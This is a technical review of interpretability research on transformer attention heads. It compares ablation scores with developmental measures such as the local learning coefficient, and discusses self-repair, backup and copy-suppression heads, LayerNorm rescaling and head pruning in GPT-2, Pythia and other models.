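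A comparison with direct effects would be more informative, since self-repair does not change the ablated head's own term in the logit. If susceptibilities detect contributions that self-repair masks, they should be related to the head's direct contribution to each token's logit. For each token, Baker and colleagues averaged the weights that turn a head's output into logits and compared the result with the head's average susceptibility on that token. The relationship was very weak, and its direction varied from head to head. The test was crude, because averaging the weights ignores which parts of a head's output are active in a given text. The result neither supports nor refutes the case for susceptibilities.

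### Larger models

A 3-million-parameter model without MLPs is very different from the models in which researchers have documented self-repair. Baker and colleagues report that they could compute susceptibilities for all 384 heads in each of two larger models from the open Pythia family, for about $2,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-410M and $5,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-1.4B. Cost therefore makes it harder to follow a large model through training, but it is not a serious obstacle to scoring the model's heads once.

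In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) described each of 780,000 tokens in context by a list of susceptibilities, one for each head in Pythia-14M. They found 510 groups of tokens with similar lists. An asterisk used for multiplication fell into different groups from one used to mark italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a group. The lists therefore reflect a token's role in the text as well as its identity.

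Gordon and colleagues attribute the groups to patterns in the data, which they call modes. On this account, a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to the patterns that make the token likely in its context. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Before the model has learned a pattern, its response to that pattern should be close to zero.

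Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into recurring features. Of the 510 groups, 259 matched a feature from Pythia-70M. The groups from Pythia-14M also stayed clustered when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in larger models, up to Pythia-1.4B, whereas random sets of tokens did not. New searches of the larger models found only 241 to 358 groups, perhaps because sampling is harder with more weights.

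This makes it less likely that susceptibilities are just sampler noise or a peculiarity of one tiny model. It does not show which heads matter, because the groups contain tokens, and a group can be distinct when many heads each respond a little differently. The match with sparse autoencoders likewise supports the token groups, not any particular head's score. Showing that ablation understates a head in one of these models would require comparing the measures head by head.

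### Small changes and full removal

Baker and colleagues mention in their discussion of related work that self-repair obscures the effect of ablation. They do not test whether susceptibilities avoid this problem, and George Wang and colleagues do not discuss self-repair. Still, one can reasonably argue that measures based on small changes to the weights could avoid the problem.

Ablation removes a head's entire output, which can trigger self-repair. In GPT-2 small, the later backup heads attend to Mary more once the name movers' output is gone. A small change to a name mover's weights would leave most of its output in the residual stream. If a backup head responds only when most of that output is gone, it would not compensate for the small change, and the loss would reflect the change's full effect.

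In the earlier example, ablating head A lowered the logit by 0.6, because its backup restored 1.4 of the 2.0 that A contributed. Suppose a small change to A's weights reduces its contribution by 5%, or 0.1. If the backup does not respond, the logit falls by the full 0.1. This drop is in proportion to A's contribution of 2.0, so it gives a fair indication of that contribution's size.

Ablation may also put the model into a state unlike any that occurred in training. Baker and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that "self-repair" may be the wrong description of what happens then. SGLD favours weights whose loss is close to the trained model's, so it should disturb the rest of the network less than ablation does.

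The argument depends on how the backup responds to small changes, because the later parts of the model keep running while SGLD moves the head's weights. If the backup restored 70% of any shortfall, however small, it would reduce the fall of 0.1 to 0.03, and the developmental measure would understate the head as much as ablation does. The argument also requires the changes to be small in practice. With the setting γ = 200 that George Wang and colleagues used, a weight that the loss does not constrain at all would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and all of the head's weights move at once. One would have to measure whether this leaves most of the head's output intact.

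The claim to test is therefore that small changes to the weights of a head with a backup raise the loss about as much as they would if the backup could not respond.

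## The case that developmental measures count heads that do little

Training can constrain a head's weights without making the head important. If this happens often, many heads with high developmental scores and low ablation scores do little, and self-repair does not explain their low ablation scores. These heads must still have some effect, because the LLC is defined so that a head that affects nothing cannot have a high score.

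### Weights that affect nothing

If no later part of the model responds to a head's output, the head's weights can take any value without changing the loss. Every direction in those weights is then unused, and as Ji and colleagues note, an unused direction adds nothing to the LLC. The estimated LLC is also zero, because the loss is the same at every sampled setting of the weights. A head with a clearly positive rLLC must therefore affect some prediction on the text the researchers measured.

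That text is usually broader than the single task of an ablation study, but the two methods can disagree even on the same text. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a component writes an offset that depends only on the position in the text, plus a signal that depends on the context. On a set of artificial inputs, the signal is zero. Changing the weight that sets the offset raises the loss, so the LLC is ½. But replacing the output with its average at each position changes nothing, because on these inputs the output already equals that average. On richer text, the same replacement erases the signal and makes the predictions worse. The low ablation score came from the choice of inputs and replacement, since zero ablation would have removed the offset and shown an effect on the artificial inputs too.

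This reply works only against the claim that a flagged head does nothing at all. In theory a direction adds ½ however gently the loss rises along it, provided the rise is quadratic, so a head that is barely useful could still have a high LLC. The estimates are less generous. For an exactly quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues show that a direction with curvature μ adds

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

With the settings George Wang and colleagues used (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), a direction with a curvature of 0.1 adds about 0.007 to the estimate. A direction needs a curvature of about 6.7 to add ¼, half the full amount. A word pattern that hardly affects the average loss therefore adds very little, although many such patterns could still add up.

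### Complexity without importance

The sceptic next argues that the rLLC measures a head's complexity, not its contribution. An induction head needs only one rule, to continue a repeated sequence. The bracket-matching head 1:5 is also simple. When George Wang and colleagues ablated it, bracket-like pairs accounted for 98% of the tokens whose prediction worsened most. Head 1:4, by contrast, has learned many set phrases, such as "keep … safe", "accused … of" and "Associated Press". Heads that had memorised more phrases tended to have higher rLLCs.

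A head can memorise a long list of phrases and still lower the average loss very little. Suppose one head applies a single rule that lowers the loss by 0.5 on 4% of tokens, which lowers the average loss by 0.02. Another head stores 300 phrases that together cover 1% of tokens, and it also lowers the loss by 0.5 on those tokens. It lowers the average by only 0.005, a quarter as much, but its weights have to hold far more information.

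In the two-layer model, however, the rLLC and ablation rankings matched closely, which suggests that the more complex heads were mostly also the more important ones. The rLLC also depends on the text, and the multigram heads scored lower on code. A measure of everything a head had memorised would not vary with the text, so the rLLC is better understood as the amount of information in a head's weights that is useful for a given kind of text.

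That is closer to importance than the sceptic allows, but a compact rule that the model uses constantly can still get a low score. The rankings matched closely for sixteen heads in one very small model, but Ji and colleagues found a looser match in Pythia-1B.

### How the heads got their labels

The main evidence that the rLLC sorts heads sensibly is that its groups match the types of head, but ablation helped to define those types. George Wang and colleagues identified the previous-token, current-token and induction heads by how they attend. They called the rest multigram heads, and worked out what each one did from the 1,000 tokens harmed most when they mean-ablated it. They checked, in order, whether each token continued a repeated sequence, closed a bracket or similar pair, completed a known phrase with a gap, or completed a run of adjacent tokens that appeared at least twice in the list.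 They then labelled the head by the pattern that explained the most tokens. A head could count as a bracket head even if brackets explained 30% of its tokens and 40% were unexplained.

This procedure has no label for an idle head. Every head has 1,000 most affected tokens, even if the effects are tiny, and any head without a special attention pattern is labeled a multigram head by default. A head that did very little could therefore have received a label that seemed to confirm its rLLC. The problem is worst for the correlation between the rLLC and the number of multigrams, because that number came entirely from ablation.

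But the circularity is only partial. The rLLC curves most clearly separate the two induction heads from the rest of layer 1, and those two heads were labeled using attention scores. Some of the other evidence comes from the weights. George Wang and colleagues computed composition scores, which measure how strongly one head's output can influence where a later head attends. The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers rose during the stage when the induction heads formed. This supports the rLLCs' earlier suggestion that the layer 0 heads had begun to assist layer 1.

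The circularity also does not help the sceptic much. The rLLC ranking barely differed from the ablation ranking, which depends on effect size and not on the labels. If the rLLC gave high scores to heads that do little, the two rankings should have differed more.

### Roles that move during training

A head's high score may be left over from a job it used to do. George Wang and colleagues document several changes in heads' roles between step 8,500 and the end of training at about step 50,000.

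| Head | Role at step 8,500 | Role at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Predicts "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" | Predicts "ago" only as part of a word, as in "Santiago" |
| 1:0 | No apparent part in predicting "ago" | Predicts "ago" after periods of time |
| 0:7 | Completes words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", and the "than" in comparisons | Supports bracket matching, while 1:1 handles comparisons |
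| 0:1 and 0:4 | Predict simple word sequences | Previous-token heads |

The LLC depends only on the loss around the current weights, not on what a head did earlier in training. If a head still contains weights for an earlier function that no longer affects any prediction, changing those weights does not change the loss, so they add nothing to the LLC. The evidence is consistent with this. In all four training runs, the rLLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after the stage in which the model learns common sequences, which would not happen if the score merely accumulated a head's past.

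The whole curve is more likely to mislead than the final score, because the clustering algorithms compared the heads at every checkpoint, so an early difference could count as much as a late one. George Wang and colleagues suggest that early attention to spaces may have set the curve of head 0:0 apart, which could be why one grouping separated it from the other multigram heads. The curves are useful for finding when a role formed, but the final score is the better guide to whether a head still has that role.

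A model can do better at its training task by abandoning something it has learned. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of number pairs, where each sequence followed a hidden linear rule from a fixed set. A model can predict the next number by ridge regression, which fits a rule to the examples in the sequence and so works for rules outside the set. It can also memorise the set and average its rules, weighted by how well they fit the examples. With sets of intermediate size, the models first came close to ridge regression and later moved to the memorised rules. Their error on unfamiliar rules fell and then rose.

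Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity, and their LLC estimates support the explanation. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, the favoured solution after n examples is roughly the one with the smaller value of

n × loss + LLC × log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 20, and a complex one has a loss of 0.20 and an LLC of 50. At n = 1,000 the totals (n × loss + LLC × ln n) are 438 and 545, so the theory favours the simple solution. At n = 10,000 they are 3,184 and 2,461, so it favours the complex one. A general structure can therefore form early and fade later even when training goes normally. But Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of whole models, so their results do not show what happens to a single head's score when its role fades.

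It is also unclear how completely the roles moved in the language model, because the evidence for the migrations in the table comes largely from ablating one head at a time. If 0:0 still promotes "ago" and 1:0 now does too, removing 0:0 may do little harm, and "ago" would drop off the list of tokens affected by ablating 0:0. Head 1:0 is also in a later layer, so its output could change when 0:0 is removed. Showing that 0:0 has lost the pattern would require ablating both heads and comparing the damage with that from ablating 1:0 alone.

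### What pruning shows

Researchers have known for years that they can remove many heads with little loss of performance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and penalised open gates. In an English–Russian translation model, they removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a score that compares a translation with human ones. The method removed heads with specialised roles last.

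This does not show that the 38 heads did nothing before they were pruned. The weights kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could learn to replace some of what the pruned heads had contributed. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right logit, and after its gate closes another head learns to add the same amount. The final model performs as well as before, although the first head was contributing until its gate closed. Pruning with retraining shows how many heads are enough to maintain performance, which can be far fewer than the number that contributed before pruning.

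Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, ruled out relearning by freezing all the weights and training only the gates. They penalised any rise in loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and added a small penalty for every head that stayed active. In GPT-2 XL, the gates removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. They then gave the model the first 16 tokens of training passages it had memorised and counted how often it reproduced the next 16 exactly.

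| Heads removed from GPT-2 XL | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | Memorised passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.08 | 5,590 |
| 729 chosen by the gates | 9.16 | 315 |
| 729 chosen at random | 146.82 | 140 |

This is much stronger evidence for the sceptic, since about 61% of the heads were unnecessary for one kind of text without any retraining. But removing them improved the perplexity on that text, WikiText, so as a group they had been making the predictions worse rather than having no effect. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the gates removed a different set of 558 heads.

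The loss of memorised passages suggests that the heads were useful elsewhere, but the count exaggerates how much, because a single wrong token spoils a passage. If pruning left each token right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all 16 would be right only about 7% of the time. Random removal destroyed even more passages, though the paper gives identical random counts for removing 729 and 558 heads, so at least one set is probably a mistake. The gap between the model's two highest logits is better evidence. After pruning, it fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other passages. Some of the fall may come from the remaining heads, which attended less sharply after pruning, but the removed heads evidently mattered much more on memorised text.

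Other results also suggest that inactivity depends on the text. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose which heads to switch off separately for each input. Looking for unusually small outputs mostly worked. Across 14 models, they could zero more than 12% of the heads on average while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. They also cite an experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A head that is inactive on most inputs may still have weights that training constrained through the inputs on which it is active. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model's preference for the right answer can weaken considerably without changing which answer it picks.

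Pruning also does not reliably distinguish idle heads from duplicates. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a model with H heads and data with F hidden features can lose about H − F heads with little harm if the remaining output is rescaled. With eight heads and three features, about five can be removed, and this would be true whether those five did nothing or repeated the work of the other three. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) criticises early pruning methods for judging heads in isolation and ignoring such overlap. The same criticism applies to the rLLC of a single head.

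### Heads trained to stay quiet

The sceptic's best case is a head whose weights training has constrained so that it does nothing. A head's attention must add up to one at every position, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something. Many heads then attend to the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that this token's value vector, which is what the head takes from it, is often close to zero. The head's output is then close to zero too. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such heads as dumping grounds for unneeded attention and reports that pruning them preserves the model's predictions.

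The loss need not be flat around the weights of these heads. Suppose a head gives all its attention to the first token, whose value is zero, and each unit of value would add 3 to a wrong logit. Removing the head changes nothing, but if a small change to its weights moves the value from zero to 0.1, the head adds 0.3 to the wrong logit at every position. A negative value would also raise the loss if the model depends on the logits as they are. The loss then rises on both sides of the trained weight, so that direction can add ½ to the LLC, as much as a direction in a useful head. A sampler that moves the weights a long way would make the problem worse, because the head would start adding noise to the logits.

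The flat-directions reply does not cover this case. The head's weights do affect predictions, but only because other settings would be harmful. None of these pruning studies computed an LLC, so it is unclear how large the resulting scores are in practice. Other directions in the same head may be nearly flat. For instance, if the head's attention is firmly fixed on the first token, small changes to the weights that control attention hardly move it.

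Measuring a head's direct effect on the correct logit helps to distinguish a quiet head, which adds almost nothing to that logit, from a head whose loss the model repairs. It may not distinguish a quiet head from a backup head, which can also add almost nothing while the main heads are working. To see that difference, someone would have to remove the main heads.

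## How much of an ablation later layers undo

Idle heads, backup heads and heads whose loss the model repairs can all have low ablation scores. The most likely reason for a low score depends on how often repair occurs and how much it restores. If later layers usually restored most of what an ablation removes, many important heads would have low scores, but if they usually restored only a few per cent, a low score would nearly always mean that the head does little for the task. In the IOI knockout in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% to 11%, which suggests that repair can be large, but this result covers one task in one small model.

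Researchers have also measured repair on factual prompts and ordinary text, and in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Repair is common and often large, but it varies too much to summarize with a single percentage.

### Whole attention layers

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One prompt is about which sport Honus Wagner played, and the correct continuation is "baseball". They tested each attention layer of their 32-layer Chinchilla model in the same way.

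1. Run the model and record how much each attention layer and MLP adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred next token.
2. Replace one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and let everything after it recompute.
3. Record the direct contributions again, and add up the changes in the later layers.

When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Repair was incomplete on average for every ablated layer past layer 13. The later layers' response was quite predictable at some depths. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23, the layer's direct contribution on each prompt explained 92% of the variance in that response. This percentage measures how regular the response was, not how much of the lost logit it restored.

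Both later attention layers and late MLPs compensated for the ablation. In the individual cases that McGrath and colleagues show, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the others hardly changed. When they ablated layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. The late MLPs often lower the logit of the preferred token in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. The deeper the ablated layer, the more of the repair came from these MLPs. At layer 23, where the repair was most predictable, the MLPs rather than other attention layers supplied almost all of it.

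Dropout cannot explain the repair, because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor robustness, but they did not test this.

These results do not transfer directly to single heads. Ablating a whole layer does more damage than ablating one head, and it also removes any other heads in that layer that do the same work.

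### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens of the Pile. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation) and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. If a head's direct effect on that logit is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair.

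Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda measured the average repair of each head's ablation on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the later-layer heads led to repair on these tokens, but the repair was usually incomplete.

Rushing and Nanda do not give an overall percentage for repair, and they reject any simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired". The amount varies between heads, and between tokens for the same head. In Pythia-410M, head 14 of layer 20 often had a sizeable direct effect, but ablating it changed the logit by an amount that was not clearly related to that effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair this head almost completely. They chose the head by hand as an illustration, so it is unclear how typical it is.

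On some tokens the model overcorrects. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and the model restores 0.7 after the head is ablated, the logit rises by 0.2, and the head appears to have harmed the prediction. Averaging over tokens can hide this. If the head's direct effect is 0.5 on two tokens, and the model restores 0.7 on one and 0.1 on the other, the average repair is 80% of the direct effect, even though the model overcorrected on the first token and restored only 20% on the second. A head's average ablation score could be close to zero because the model repairs the ablation evenly, or because large losses on some tokens cancel gains on others.

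### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

In a Pythia model, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer all read the same residual stream, so only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair when they ablated heads in the last layer, so LayerNorm had to be responsible.

If σ is the length-dependent number by which LayerNorm divides the stream in the intact model, and σ′ is its value after the ablation, then for a head in the last layer

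change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 12 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. Ablating the head shortens the stream slightly, so σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.50.

Suppose the head's direct effect is only 0.2. The first term is still 0.24, but the second is about −0.20, so the logit rises by 0.04. Rescaling alone can therefore overcorrect, most easily for heads with modest direct effects.

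This kind of repair magnifies the remaining logit differences, including those that favor wrong tokens, without recovering any information the head supplied. If a wrong token is 3 logits ahead of the right one after the ablation, a ratio of 1.02 increases its lead by 0.06.

When a head strongly promotes the right answer on a token, other components probably promote it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. A replacement output from unrelated text seldom does, so ablation tends to shorten the stream. Rushing and Nanda measured σ before and after ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. σ fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

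Their rough estimate is that LayerNorm restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, because dividing by small direct effects gave extreme values. If rescaling restored more than the full direct effect on 30% of tokens and reduced it further on the other 70%, this average would still be 30%. They also describe the figure as a share of the repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. If a model restored 60% of a direct effect and LayerNorm supplied 30 of those 60 percentage points, LayerNorm would account for half the repair.

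LayerNorm played a smaller role in other experiments. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the right name in IOI sentences. The model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference, and only about 0.14 of that came from rescaling. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to LayerNorm. However, they set neurons involved in true-or-false judgements to the values those neurons take for the opposite answer rather than deleting them, and this need not shorten the residual stream. LayerNorm's share evidently depends on the intervention, and zero ablation is particularly likely to inflate it.

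### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues measured the late MLPs only as whole layers. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on its input. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible for the repair.

In the intact model, individual neurons erase part of a head's contribution to a token's logit. When a researcher ablates the head, these neurons subtract less from that logit, a mechanism called anti-erasure.

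Rushing and Nanda tested this with a head in Pythia-160M that writes to the stream just before the final MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens where that layer repaired the most, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit on these tokens, so measuring only the whole layer would not have revealed the erasure.

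A few neurons can account for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and the most helpful one restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But picking out the most helpful neurons overstates their contribution. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed their output by small amounts, and many of those changes cancelled out. Suppose ten neurons restore 0.5 in total, and thousands of others together subtract 0.2. The layer restores only 0.3, so the ten neurons appear to explain more than all of the repair.

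The neurons that compensate for an ablated head also vary with the text. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher therefore cannot identify these neurons once and hold them fixed in every later experiment.

### Do layers refine a draft?

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation called the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer's update tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task. The earliest one to detect the cue for the task performs it, and its output keeps later heads from repeating it. If a researcher ablates that head, the cue is still in the stream but the inhibiting output is missing, so a later head performs the task. Repair would then result from the model's ordinary computation and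 wouldn't require dedicated backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to the residual stream that the head reads. In GPT-2 medium, head 1 of layer 21 then contributed less, as if its output marked the task as done, and the reduction grew in proportion to the amount they added. In GPT-2 small, they also gave the backup name movers the same input that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same cue. On more general text, the backups sometimes copy names even when the name movers are intact.

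But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis does not predict. Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that previous-token and induction heads do not appear to undergo repair. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives reason to doubt this for induction heads. Ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain on repeated sequences, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, so these models have other ways to continue a repeated sequence. But the result doesn't show whether other heads took over after the ablation or were already working in parallel, and only taking over would support iterative inference.

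The evidence is better that layers revise earlier layers' work even without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream using cosine similarity, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If the two vectors have equal length, the second layer then removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart did not usually oppose each other.

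Patrawala and colleagues also varied how much of a layer's output the next layer received. Doubling the output strengthened the correction, and reducing it weakened the correction almost linearly. When they removed the output entirely, the correction often turned into support, meaning the next layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing output. This resembles self-repair, but they warn that such a large change puts the model in an unnatural state and that a different mechanism may produce the support.

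The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues examined how small changes to a layer's input affect its output in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the layer almost completely cancelled some directions written by the previous layer and reinforced others. They suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this explanation directly.

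This mechanism cannot account for all self-repair. It is absent from GPT-2, where researchers have documented backup heads in the most detail, and it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas most measurements of repair concern later ones. But it shows that opposition between layers is normal in several widely used model families. The open OLMo 7B model had no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. Opposition began to appear in the middle layers by 21% and then strengthened, so models learn it rather than getting it from their architecture alone.

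### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues found that repair on IOI sentences became less complete as models grew. The opposite trend would have made ablation least reliable in the largest models, which matter most. The researchers tested six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 from the logit difference, then traced where the repair came from.

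| Model | Contribution removed | Restored by name-suppressing heads | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLPs | Restored by rescaling | Loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
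| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models overcorrected slightly, so ablating important heads made them favour the right name a little more. The larger models restored 46%, 32% and 32% of the removed contribution. Most of the change occurred between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues tested only one model of each size, so it is hard to tell whether the change is a general effect of scale or specific to these models.

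Pythia-410M relied mainly on suppressing heads, which resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, these heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, so they could restore a lot of it by suppressing it less. In Pythia-12B, they lowered it by only about 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct for this, while larger models need less correction.

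The larger models still have backup heads. In Pythia-12B, all the heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups restored only 0.07 in total. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the most helpful of these heads at their original outputs, the remaining loss grew by 0.30. Some heads may reduce the loss while others increase it, though this experiment does not establish that.

In Pythia-1B, one form of repair can hide another. A single backup head supplied at least 90% of the helpful response from the other heads. Preventing it from responding reduced the logit difference by only another 0.10, even though the other heads had restored 1.11 in total. When Gupta and colleagues also held the suppressing heads fixed, the remaining loss rose to 0.82, about the full contribution they had removed. The suppressing heads probably suppress less when the backup head cannot respond. Blocking only the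 backup head would therefore understate its importance, just as ablating only the main heads understates theirs.

The 32% for Pythia-6.9B is much lower than the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of about the same size, but the experiments differ in too many ways to compare the figures directly. For instance, Gupta and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of two names. A later component that raises both logits by 0.5 restores nothing by that measure, but it would restore 0.5 if the measure were the logit of one token.

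Gupta and colleagues also damaged the heads without removing them, by rounding their weights to 4 bits. In Pythia-410M, doing this to ten heads reduced their direct contribution by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The model therefore offset about 68% of this reduction while the heads were still active. This result weakens the argument that measures based on changes to the weights avoid self-repair. It does not refute the argument, because the rounding was deliberately crude and affected ten heads at once, whereas the rLLC varies the weights of one head and favours settings with a low loss.

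### What direct effects leave out

Most of these repair measurements depend on the direct effect. This measure is most informative for components near the end of the model, whose outputs promote or suppress particular tokens. Earlier components often write information that other heads use. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

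The previous-token head in an induction circuit helps a later induction head but doesn't itself promote any next token, so its direct effect is about zero. If someone ablates this head and another head supplies the same information, the prediction stays the same and the change in the logit is also about zero. Measuring repair as the difference between these two values therefore gives about zero, although the model has repaired the loss completely.

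Ahmad and colleagues argue that researchers have found compensating components only in late layers because direct effects become less reliable further from the output. Repair in the early layers may therefore be more common than the measurements suggest. An early head with a high developmental score, a low direct effect and a low ablation score could be idle on the task or have a backup that supplies the same intermediate information, and its direct effect cannot show which is true.

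Even near the output, the reading is approximate because it holds σ fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared this reading with the effect of removing each head's direct contribution and letting LayerNorm respond. The two differed by 49% of the effect's size on average in the original model, but agreed exactly after the model was fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Much of the discrepancy is probably the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda count as repair. A study that includes LayerNorm's response in the direct effect will therefore report less repair than one that holds σ fixed, even if the model behaves identically in both.

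Some components act mainly by changing σ. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that barely promote or suppress any token but change the model's confidence by altering the residual stream's length. Their direct effect can be a small fraction of their total effect, so a study of direct effects could easily miss them.

Some direct readings are still informative despite these problems. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared readings through the unembedding with direct effects from path patching. The results differed in size but showed largely the same pattern. Rankings of late components are probably more trustworthy than exact percentages of repair.

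### Unusual internal states

An ablation can also cause some of the response that researchers measure, because it may put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but after finding the LayerNorm effect, they concluded that at least some repair is an accidental consequence of the ablation.

One recommendation is either to avoid zero ablation, which changes the residual stream's length most, or to hold LayerNorm's scale fixed during the ablation. Path patching also helps by changing only selected connections. But a resampled output can still be unnatural in context, because it comes from a different text than the rest of the stream.

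The concern applies less to counterweights, which already oppose the head on ordinary text, than to a backup head that contributes almost nothing until the main heads fail. If ordinary text never produces the state that activates the backup head, its response may be a reaction to the ablation, and researchers may learn little from it about the backup head's usual role.

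## Whether backup heads are idle until something is removed

Wang and colleagues found that some backup name movers already favoured the right name slightly before anyone ablated the regular name movers. They still introduce the backups as heads that copy names only after that ablation, and descriptions of backup heads often suggest that they do nothing until the main heads fail.

A later component could contribute more after an ablation for two reasons. It may be dormant, contributing nothing while the main heads' signal is present and switching on when the signal disappears. Or the compensation may be standing: the component's contribution already depends on the signal in the intact model and rises when the signal is removed. The difference affects developmental measures because a dormant backup would not react to small changes in the main heads' weights.

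### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of standing opposition is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* describes how the head works in three steps on the example "All's fair in love and".

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that already occurs in the text.
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

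The head does this on ordinary web text as well as in sentences about two names. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

Copy suppression depends on an existing prediction. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 attends less to that name and lowers its logit less. The logit difference therefore partly recovers, even though no component has taken over the name movers' function.

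To measure how much of the repair works this way, the researchers ablated name movers and recorded the change in each later head's direct contribution. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total change. This figure comes from one task in one small model and excludes repair by MLPs.

The other 61% came from heads that had no large negative contribution to release, including the backup name movers. The name movers' output keeps the later backups from attending to a name the name movers have copied. This connection is also always present, but it suppresses helpful heads instead of activating harmful ones. The backups also seem to respond to a different part of the name movers' output. When the researchers removed the part that directly promotes Mary, most backups' contributions hardly changed.

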